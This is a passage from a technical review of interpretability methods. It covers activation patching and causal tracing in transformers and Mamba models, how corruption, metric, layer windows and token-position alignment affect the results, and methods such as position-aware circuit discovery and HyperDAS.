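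They also connected this effect to ROME. A ROME edit changes the MLP's output in nearly the same way as a modified patch along one direction, and the two had very similar results in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the patch's direction that the output matrix ignores, the patch's rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

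*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it covers explanations that most researchers would accept. It attributes the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the label depends on how one divides up the network. If we rotate the axes of the three-unit example, the illusory direction becomes the one that transmits the input.

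Most maps by layer and token position avoid this problem because each patch copies a complete state, including the parts that normally cancel out. The warning applies when a researcher goes from claiming that a position matters to claiming that a specific direction at that position represents the city.

### How corruption and metric change the map

The size and location of a peak also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. They found the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

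Noise may disrupt the model's normal mechanisms as well as remove information. Some evidence comes from the name task. In clean runs, the attention heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the pattern was the same but with the two names exchanged. After noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them fully recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

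Zhang and Nanda found sharper peaks with swaps for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, and they don't conclude that the peak under noise is false. Their comparison also concerns MLP outputs, not whole hidden states. If two prompts differ only in the subject, the difference can reach other tokens only through attention, so restoring the states of all the subject's tokens early enough must restore the answer with either method. The weaker peak calls into question how much the middle MLPs add at the subject's last token.

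The metric also affects the comparison between token positions. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token swaps and probability as the metric, the last subject token appears more than four times as important as the middle ones. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The preference for the last token therefore depends partly on the metric, at least for MLP outputs.

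### How a window of layers can create a peak

Many studies, including *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, follow Meng and colleagues in restoring a window of adjacent MLP layers instead of a single layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak from restoring the layers together was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

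Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than restoring a single layer. This may be because it stops corrupted information from passing through the MLPs inside the window, whereas a single restored layer still has corrupted neighbours. The layers may also perform a step together that none of them can perform alone.

Measuring effects in probability can make the effect of a joint patch larger than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 4 below that of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 1.8%, and restoring each of five MLP layers raises it by 1. Restoring one layer brings the probability to 4.7%, a gain of about 3 percentage points, so the gains from five separate patches add up to about 15 points. Restoring all five together puts the logit of "Paris" 1 above its rival's and raises its probability to 73%, a gain of 71 points. The layers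 contribute equally and independently to the logit, but the joint patch has almost five times the combined effect of the separate patches on the probability.

Windows can also shift the peak. Hase and colleagues explain that with a window of ten layers, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below the first. The value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Even if all layers contributed equally, layer 5 would appear more important than layer 1. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

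Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. A peak from a window can show that a group of layers is sufficient together, but not which layer in the group is most important.

### Corrupting the relation instead of the subject

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject, so their maps trace information about the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the subject intact and added noise to the tokens that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of". Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect averaged over layers was 2.23 percentage points at the last relation token and at most 0.06 at any other position. The pattern was similar in GPT-J. In Llama 2, the effects were much smaller but also highest at the last relation token.

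The two maps are compatible, and part of the difference between them follows from the causal mask. If the relation comes after the subject, noise on the relation can't change the subject's states, so restoring those states has no effect. The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so a strong effect there is less surprising than one at the subject.

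The changes across layers at that last token are more informative. Liu and colleagues converted the token's states into vocabulary scores and counted how many of the top 50 words were possible answers for the relation, such as countries for citizenship. The share rose until about layer 36 of 48. Setting MLP outputs at that token to zero reduced the share much more than setting attention outputs to zero. The model thus seems to build up information about the relation, as it does about the subject, but at a different position and over a longer range of layers.

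An edit at the last subject token takes effect before the model has processed the relation, so it can also change other facts about the subject. In an example from Liu and colleagues, after ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gives answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. An edit can also succeed at the last relation token. Liu and colleagues edited a middle-to-late layer there, with an added constraint to limit the change to the chosen subject. Their method improved on earlier ones by over 30% on a test of whether the subject's other facts stayed the same, and it remained competitive on the usual measures.

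### Rewording the same fact

If tracing identified a fixed place for each fact, different wordings of the same fact should lead to the same layer. Benz and colleagues tested this with a few prompts in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
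| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

Rewording the prompt moved the peak by up to eight layers for the Eiffel Tower and by four for the Space Needle. Benz and colleagues describe these as exploratory cases and note that the results still tended to fall in a similar region of the model. The cases give reason to doubt the exact layer found with any one prompt, but they do not support a general estimate of how far rewording moves the peak.

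Two of the prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", begin with the same words. The causal mask makes the clean states at the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" identical in every layer, yet the traced layer moved from 16 to 20. The difference must come from the words after the name or from the random noise.

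## Matching token positions between different prompts

Token positions don't line up between two prompts when one name has more tokens than the other. For example, if a model splits "Space Needle" into two tokens and "Colosseum" into four, the word "is" comes two positions later in "The famous Colosseum is in" than in "The famous Space Needle is in".

| Position | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
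| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | famous | famous |
| 3 | Space | Colosseum, piece 1 |
| 4 | Needle | Colosseum, piece 2 |
| 5 | is | Colosseum, piece 3 |
| 6 | in | Colosseum, piece 4 |
| 7 | – | is |
| 8 | – | in |

Position 5 is "is" in the first prompt and the middle of "Colosseum" in the second. Copying the state from the first into the second may well change the answer, but the researcher couldn't tell whether the patch supplied useful information or just broke the name. Positions 7 and 8 have no counterpart in the other prompt.

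### Templates, labels and shifted positions

Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing prompts whose token positions already match. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives every corrupted prompt the same number of tokens as its clean partner. Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned, for example when one has a longer name but a shorter verb. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore also requires every word boundary in its five-word sentence openings to fall at the same token position in both prompts.

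Matching token positions reduces the number of usable examples. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, compares each real name with three partly or wholly invented ones. The four names had to have the same number of tokens, as did their four prompts, and the real name had to produce a clearly higher probability than the fully invented one. Only 168 sets met these requirements.

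A fixed template also limits what the result applies to. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a model used different circuits (sets of components and connections that carry out a task) for different templates of the same task. Since nobody can test every template, the paper suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. But Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable. They varied how common the tokens were, not the template, so their result doesn't refute the template finding, but it means that differing connections are weak evidence of differing mechanisms.

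When the difference in length is known, a researcher can shift the positions instead. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) adds a learned prefix of m vectors to prompts containing a syllogism, then matches token i of the original prompt with position i + m of the longer one. This alignment is exact, but a few positions still may not explain the result. In one group of 24 cases, copying all the prompt's states at one layer reversed 79% of the change caused by the prefix. Copying only the answer token's state reversed about 1%, and copying the syllogism's states reversed almost none of it.

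*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* handles differences inside the prompt by interpolating positions between fixed section markers. If a section runs from position 20 to 24 in one prompt and from 30 to 38 in the other, position 21 maps to 32. This keeps each state in the right section, but it matches tokens within the section by relative position, so a number in one prompt can still be matched to a unit of time in the other.

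Role labels such as "last subject token" avoid this by matching tokens according to their function. Researchers can then average results over names of any length, as Meng and colleagues did in their original experiment. However, researchers must decide in advance which tokens to label. In one set of results from *What's in a Name?*, the peak effect was 0.18 at the last subject token and 0.09 at the one before it. A researcher who labelled only the last token would have missed the effect at the earlier one.

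### What averaging over positions hides

Many automated methods for finding circuits drop positions altogether. They test edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output, and make a single decision about each edge for the whole prompt. Patching every edge separately would be slow, since even GPT-2 Small has around 10,000 of them, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects together with gradients. For an edge e from component u to component v, the estimate is

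g(e) ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

where z_u is the output of u in the clean run, z*_u is its output in the corrupted run, and ∇_v M measures how sensitive the metric M is to small changes in the input of v. The method, edge attribution patching, then adds up each edge's scores over all positions.

A made-up example with three edges and four positions shows what can go wrong.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
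|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Edge A has the strongest effects but ranks last when effects are summed across positions, because it raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another. Edge B ranks first even though its effect is small at every position. Summing absolute values corrects A's rank but still places B above C, whose single effect is three times as large as any of B's.

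Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, using the name task about Mary and John. They ranked the edges in different ways and compared the top 1%. Taking absolute values before adding up the positions, rather than after, changed 17.1% of these edges. Using the largest absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values changed 17.5%. Using different subsets of the data with the same method changed less than 4%.

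How much harm comes from summing scores over positions depends on the model and the target. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, sums scores this way and warns that opposite effects can cancel, but it found no sign that cancellation was the main limitation for the targets it examined. It also keeps a map of where each feature was active, which recovers the location information lost in the sum but not the effects that cancelled out.

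### Scoring each connection at each position

Haklay and colleagues' method gives each edge a separate score at each position. For edges within one position, the formula above works unchanged. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) had already kept separate scores by position in this way. Attention edges are harder to handle because they run from one position to another.

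An attention head gets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and the vectors it then mixes are called values. Haklay and colleagues replace one key, value or query at a time with its corrupted version, recompute the head's output z_h, and estimate the effect as

(z*_h − z_h) · ∇_z M

where the gradient is now taken with respect to the head's output. A high score for a value means that the content brought from that position matters. A high score for a key or query means that the choice of where to attend matters.

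They build the circuit backwards from the prediction at the last position. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit, until the circuit reaches the chosen size. They then remove any part with no path back to the input.

The first test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. All the prompts had the same number of tokens, with the same meaning at each position, so scores could be averaged directly across prompts. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits but matched the behaviour of GPT-2 Small about as well. Part of this reduction comes from the counting method, since an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position, and an edge needed at only one position therefore counts many times.

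The finer graph is also much larger. For the name task it had about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

To combine prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled spans, following what they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "subject". A schema for the prompts about landmarks could have the spans "opening", "subject", "verb" and "preposition", so that "is" in one prompt corresponds to "is" in another, regardless of the length of the landmark's name.

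The circuit search then treats each span as a single position. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token-level edges between them, averaged over the prompts:

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

Here x runs over the prompts in the dataset D, and e′ over the edges in prompt x that correspond to e. To test the finished circuit, the researchers translate it back into token-level edges for each prompt and disable everything outside the circuit.

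The sum in this formula keeps the signs, so effects can still cancel within a span or between prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which applies the method to models that grade text, had to correct for this because its prompt pairs ran in both directions. A span also hides differences between its tokens. If all four pieces of "Colosseum" are in one span, the circuit can't show whether the last piece matters most.

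Designing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. Claude proposes a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merges the three into one.
2. It applies the merged schema to the fifteen prompts. The spans must cover every token and appear in the same order each time. If fewer than 80% of the prompts pass, the process starts again.
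3. It applies the schema to the whole dataset, and the researchers discard the prompts where it breaks the rules. They accept the run if at least 90% of the prompts remain.

In a second version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that the studied model's output was most sensitive to, and was instructed to give important tokens their own spans. For the prompts about years, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span when it had no mask, but separated the first two digits from the last two when it had one, as the human schema did. The schema that kept the year in one span produced small circuits that were less faithful, presumably because only the last two digits determine which answers are valid.

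In the accepted runs, between 92.4% and 100% of the prompts were valid. These were the best of three attempts, and individual attempts fell as low as 48.1%. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the threshold.

The researchers compared circuits by how often they predicted the same token as the full model. Across the year task, the name task and a test of gender bias, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. Schemas made with the mask did about as well as human-designed ones, and slightly better for the name task in Llama-3-8B. The human-designed schema for that task came from work on GPT-2 Small, so it may not have suited the larger model.

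The bias test used only sentences for which Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer instead of the correct one. Some small circuits still often gave the correct answer, and this tendency was stronger when the circuits distinguished positions. A small circuit can therefore behave differently from the full model even when it includes the highest-scoring edges.

Schemas also require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. In the name task, a prompt in which John gives something to Mary can begin "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary". The answer is "Mary" either way, but because attention runs only from later positions to earlier ones, an edge between the two names would have to point in opposite directions in the two versions. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to study the versions as separate datasets. Putting both names into one span would have allowed a single dataset,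 but it would also have mixed the name the model should output with the one it should avoid.

### Learning which tokens to patch

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, drop the requirement for matching prompts and train a second network to choose the tokens. The network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the studied model's hidden states for two prompts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It scores every pair of tokens, one from each prompt, and the option of leaving a token alone. It also selects a subspace, the part of the hidden state that should carry the country. Here it pairs "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". Copying the subspace from "Paris" to "nna" makes the model answer "France".

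The researchers tested HyperDAS on Llama-3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, a patch that targets a city's country should change the country but not the language. The previous best method also learned a subspace but always patched the last token of the entity's name.

| Type of entity | Fixed token: target changed | Fixed token: others preserved | HyperDAS: target changed | HyperDAS: others preserved |
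|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 93.9% |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% | 95.1% |
| Occupations | 50.7% | 88.1% | 50.4% | 99.1% |
| Physical objects | 85.0% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Verbs | 74.3% | 79.6% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

Averaged over both measures and all five types, HyperDAS scored 84.7% and the fixed token 76.0%. The gains are large for cities and verbs and very small for Nobel laureates. The gains can't be credited to the choice of tokens alone, because HyperDAS also adapts its subspace to each description. Sun and colleagues removed several parts of the system one at a time but did not test the full system with a fixed token.

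Both methods worked best at about layer 15 of 32. In the city prompts, HyperDAS's choice of tokens was examined at layers 7, 15 and 29. In the prompt that supplied the information, HyperDAS chose the city's name at all three layers. In the prompt that received the information, its choice at layer 7 was unstable and sometimes fell on the marker at the start of the text. At layer 15 it consistently favoured the city's name, which matches the tracing results for the last subject token. At layer 29 it often chose punctuation, such as an opening brace in a prompt written as structured data.

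HyperDAS may have selected a brace at layer 29 because it was the best option left, not because the brace stores the name of a country. By that depth, the last position has normally received the relevant information from the subject, so changing the subject's representation comes too late to affect the output. HyperDAS could not select the last position either, because the researchers hid the mention of the attribute and every token after it.

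### Finding a site or creating one

A network trained to make patches succeed may find where a model stores information, or it may find a place where new information can be forced in. Sun and colleagues discuss this risk and describe several cases where HyperDAS went wrong because of its training.

The researchers hid the attribute each prompt asked about because, when HyperDAS could see it, HyperDAS learned to patch only if it matched the attribute it had been told to change. HyperDAS could then leave the other attributes undisturbed without separating them in the hidden state.

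The scores for token pairs caused another problem. They are fractions during training, so a patch can blend several states. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of HyperDAS on occupations, each with a different penalty for spreading the scores. With no penalty, HyperDAS copied the last token of the name into most tokens of the other prompt. With a heavy penalty it blended all the states, and with a moderate one it formed clear pairs. All three versions reached about 94% when blending was allowed, so that result alone could not establish which positions mattered. Only the version with clear pairs kept working when the researchers forced each token to pair with at most one other.

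Even the successful version chose positions that are hard to explain if it was only discovering where the model represents the country. For cities with three-token names, it took the information from the last token in at least 95% of cases but usually inserted it at the second-to-last. If a state at one position represents the country, we would expect to read it and change it at the same position. A variant that treated the two prompts symmetrically used the last token for both, but its average score was only 76.9%, barely above the fixed-token method.

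Inserting the information one token early may work because the last token can still retrieve it through attention. The second-to-last token is therefore a useful place to intervene, but this doesn't show that the model normally stores the country there. The same caution applies to the subspace patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, which could change an answer through a normally dormant pathway. HyperDAS gives better evidence of where the model stores information when it agrees with methods that involve no training, as it does at layer 15.

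### Positions that change with every input

Templates, schemas and learned pairs all rely on a stable correspondence between positions in different prompts. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) study a counting task where the relevant positions depend on the content of each prompt. They trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The model must predict how often the target, the letter after the bar, occurs before the bar. It was right in 99.53% of test cases.

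In this string, the letter "v" appears at positions 1, 2, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 15. If the target were "c", the model would need positions 4, 5, 7, 14 and 16 instead, even though the text before the bar would be the same. No single list of positions describes the computation for both targets.

In the model's first layer, the target token after the bar attends to all earlier copies of the same letter and collects information about how many there are. The MLP then makes this information more precise. In the second layer, the colon token attends to the target and copies the count, which the model uses to predict the answer.

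To check this, Huang and colleagues changed one letter before the bar and patched attention outputs from the changed string into the original run. Patching the target's output alone produced the whole effect, and also patching the colon's second-layer output added almost nothing. When they patched the colon first, its output accounted for the whole effect. The last two steps therefore have stable roles, "target" and "colon", even though their position numbers vary with string length.

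The first step has no such labels. A schema could not group the copies of "v" into one span, because a span must be an unbroken run of tokens and other letters separate the copies. A single span for the whole string would satisfy the rules but would mix relevant letters with irrelevant ones.

Huang and colleagues see two ways to draw a circuit for such a task. One is to connect every position to a single node, which then has to contain all the interesting computation. The other is to draw a separate circuit for each input, which takes a lot of work and leaves the researcher to figure out what the circuits have in common. Here they share a rule, which is to attend to every earlier copy of the target letter. Applying that rule to a particular string gives the positions.

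In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues patched between strings that could differ in every respect, including length, and matched the states by role. They found that the vectors encoding the positions of the target and the colon also affected the answer. Longer strings tend to contain more copies of the target, and the model used length as a rough clue to the count. The first experiment, with its strict matching, could not have detected this because changing a single letter left the length the same.

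## Recurrent models that carry earlier tokens in one state

A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every earlier token at every layer, and attention can return to any of them. A recurrent model instead reads the text token by token and updates a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update in one layer as

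s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

and the readout as

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is the recurrent state after that token, and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the previous state is kept, B determines what enters the state, C determines what the layer reads from it, and D passes the input directly to the output. In Mamba, a family of recurrent language models introduced in 2023, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can keep some content and let the rest fade.

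Like a transformer, Mamba has a hidden state for each token at each layer. It also has a recurrent state, which after token 5 is a compressed record of tokens 1 to 5. A researcher can patch either one.

A layer whose memory s_t is a single number shows the difference. With A = 0.5, B = 1, C = 1 and D = 0, the memory after input x_t is s_t = 0.5 s_(t−1) + x_t, and the output equals the memory. The two runs differ only in the first input.

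| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean recurrent state | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted input | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted recurrent state | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

Restoring the clean input at token 2 changes nothing because that input is 1 in both runs. Restoring the recurrent state there replaces 1 with 3, and the final value becomes 0.5 × 3 + 2 = 3.5, the clean value. The indirect effect is 1 because the restored state contains half of the 4 from token 1.

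Restoring the recurrent state at token 1 or token 3 also gives 3.5. A map of these patches would show a full effect at every token, so only the start of the effect would identify the token that differs.

Restoring only the output at token 2 changes that output from 1 to 3, but the value at token 3 stays at 2.5 because the next update uses the memory, not the output. In a model with several layers, the restored output could still reach token 3 through the memories of higher layers. Each layer has its own recurrent state, so a patch to one of Mamba-2.8b's 64 layers leaves the other layers' memories corrupted.

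### The early and late sites in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b by swapping subjects. When they restored hidden states one at a time, they found the same early and late sites as in transformers. Up to about layer 46, restoring the state at the last subject token had a strong effect. Above that layer, the effect was negligible at the last subject token but jumped to 1 at the last prompt token. The division between layers was sharper than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

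The two models differ more in their components, since a Mamba layer has no separate attention and MLP. One path sends the input through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and then through the recurrent update. A second path, the gate, uses only the current token and scales the result of the first. A final matrix converts the product into the layer's output.

The researchers restored each of these in windows of ten layers. The recurrent readout had a strong effect only at the late site, like attention in GPT models, while the layer's full output had a strong effect at both sites. The gate had more effect at the early site, but very little overall. In Pythia, MLPs are important only at the early site. No component followed that pattern here, so the results don't identify a group of weights that might store the facts.

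Severing the paths at the last subject token had similar results. Below layers 27 to 28, blocking any of the three paths reduced the effect of a restored hidden state. Blocking the full output reduced it most, as expected, since this also blocks the other two.

ROME, the rank-one editing method, worked in a range of early and middle layers for each of the three matrices the researchers edited, and it worked best on the output matrix. Edits to the gate and output matrices after about layer 43 generalised less well to paraphrases. As Hase and colleagues showed for transformers, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact.

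None of these patches replaced a recurrent state. Sen Sharma and colleagues use s for the readout at a token, which is y in the equations above. Restoring this readout leaves the recurrent state of the same layer corrupted, as in the three-token example. Their map therefore covers Mamba's vectors for individual tokens, the part of its design most like a transformer.

### Blocking what one token passes on

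The attention knockout that Geva and colleagues used has no direct equivalent in a model without attention. But the recurrence is a sum, so it is possible to calculate how much each token contributes. In the example above,

s_3 = 0.25 x_1 + 0.5 x_2 + x_3

and subtracting the first term, 0.25 × 4 = 1, removes the direct contribution of token 1 to the output at token 3. In general, token k contributes C_q A_q … A_(k+1) B_k x_k to the output at a later token q.

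Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this subtraction in Mamba, but the model could often still use information from token k at token q. Mamba's convolution causes this by copying information from token k into the inputs at the next three tokens, which also carry it into the memory. A nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate and remove the information that arrives this way.

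They therefore blocked a token's effect on all later tokens at once by replacing its input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. They did this for 700 facts, ten layers at a time. Blocking the subject reduced the probability of the answer most in the early layers, where the model has to gather the pieces of the name, and at layers 43 to 48, where it apparently passes the subject's information on. The effect of blocking only the last subject token had a separate peak around layers 20 to 21. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in early to middle layers.

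The order of events resembles the one Geva and colleagues found in GPT models. However, the block also affects every token between the subject and the end of the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the last position receives the information directly.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, removed the direct contribution of one token to another over nine layers at a time, for 672 facts that all their models predicted correctly. Removing the subject's direct contribution to the last token in the middle-to-late layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer in GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. This drop shows that the direct contribution matters. However, they did not block the convolution, so some information from the subject could still have got through, and the remaining probability doesn't measure how well the model could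 do without any.

They also separated features by how quickly they decay. A feature with A near 1 keeps old content for many tokens, whereas one with A near 0 loses it almost at once. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the features had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest-decaying third had little effect. The slowly decaying features therefore seem to carry the subject's information to later tokens.

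Other links differed between the architectures. GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens mainly in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them mainly in later layers. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's contribution to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this result. It is also a reason for caution about the method, since removing information should not normally raise that probability so high.

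### Left-to-right reading as an explanation

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that left-to-right language modelling creates the early site, regardless of architecture, because the end of the name is the first point where the model can identify the subject and start using stored information about it. They expect the same pattern in future left-to-right models.

The Mamba results support part of this hypothesis, because they show that the early site requires neither attention nor separate MLPs. But they don't isolate reading order as the cause, because Mamba and Pythia are also both trained to predict the next token and both pass hidden states up through a stack of layers. Masked diffusion models complicate the hypothesis further, because they have an early site too and can use text on both sides of a token.

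### A name that moves one position forward

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, patched the recurrent state of Mamba-370m, which has 48 layers, on a version of the name task with three people. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model should name Lucas. The model was right about 96% of the time. Because they patched by position number, they could use only three templates, all with the names in the same positions.

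Layer 39 was a bottleneck. Patching its input changed the answer more than patching the input to any other layer except layer 0. The researchers then corrupted the transfer of information between tokens in all layers and reopened one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until the model reached about 90% accuracy. Layer 39 was always the first choice. Layer 15 was also in every resulting set, whereas layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

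In layer 39, the convolution shifted each name one token forward. It has separate weights for the current token and each token before it, so the researchers could patch each token's contribution separately. Only the previous token's contribution mattered, at the position just after the name. In "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", information about Isaac would enter the memory at the comma.

They then replaced layer 39's recurrent state with its corrupted version at one token at a time. These patches had an effect at every token from the one after the changed name to the last token of the prompt. The three-token example leads us to expect this unbroken band, since patching the recurrent state at any of these tokens changes the record of everything before it. Patching the layer's output, which is added to the hidden state, had an effect only at the last token. So for the same name and layer, patching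 the input matters at the name itself, patching the recurrent state matters at every token after the name, and patching the output matters at the last token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the inputs to layer 39's recurrent update at the token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's gave the intended answer in more than 95% of cases. Averages from any of the first three name positions worked equally well at the other two, but swaps between those positions and the two in the second half of the prompt worked less well. The memory at this layer may therefore not record which of the first three positions a name occupied, although they point out that other parts of the model could have corrected a wrong position. They don't know why the convolution shifts the names.

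### Storing pairs by key

A study of a simpler task gives one reason why such a shift could be useful. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models on lists of pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7". To produce "3" when "B" appears again, the model must have stored the value 3 together with the key B, but the two arrive as separate tokens.

The convolution solves this by copying the previous token forward, so that when the model reads "3", the input to the memory contains both "B" and "3". In a simplified model where nothing decays, the memory after n pairs is

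H = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_n k_nᵀ

where k is the vector for a key and v the vector for its value. To look up a query q, the model computes Hq, which weights each value by how closely its key matches q. Without the convolution, a trained model of this kind failed completely.

If all keys were at right angles, the lookup would return exactly the right value. That would require as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, so the model uses vectors with fewer dimensions, which overlap slightly. For example, if the keys are k_A = (1, 0) and k_B = (0.6, 0.8), querying with k_B gives 1 × v_3 + 0.6 × v_6, where v_3 and v_6 are the vectors for the two values. The model still favours 3, but the value 6 interferes, and every additional pair adds more interference. Koren and colleagues compare the memory to a hash table, which converts keys into short codes and uses the codes to find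 the stored values.

They derived how large the memory must be. For a single query, the probability of correct recall is approximately

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V))

where N is the state size per channel, D the size of the token vectors, F the number of pairs, V the vocabulary size, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With N = 16, D = 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, this gives about 97% for 16 pairs and 44% for 64. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary.

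The formula is for a one-layer linear model. Full Mamba models followed the same curve after the researchers adjusted one constant. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, recall also became less accurate as the number of pairs grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

On this account, the first assumption behind the heat map, that each position has its own replaceable state, fails for the recurrent state. The pair "B 3" is one term in a sum, and that term is spread over the same numbers as all the others. A researcher could still change the pair by adding (v_5 − v_3) k_Bᵀ to the memory, which replaces 3 with 5 and disturbs the other pairs only to the extent that their keys overlap with B's. This patch selects the information by its key rather than by the position where "B 3" occurred.

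Experiments that disturb large parts of the memory can't reveal this structure. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) perturbed the parts of Mamba-130M that respond most to memory updates. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 40 to 231 on prompts about capitals. But they perturbed 668 of 768 components, so the result shows that the model depends on its recurrent computation but doesn't locate any fact within it.

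### Reading words from the recurrent state

Wang and Reid tried to read the memory directly with the Jacobian lens, a method first developed for transformers. It estimates which words a hidden state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state affects the model's final-layer vectors at the current and later tokens, and averaged the result over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia:

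J = E[∂Z/∂h]

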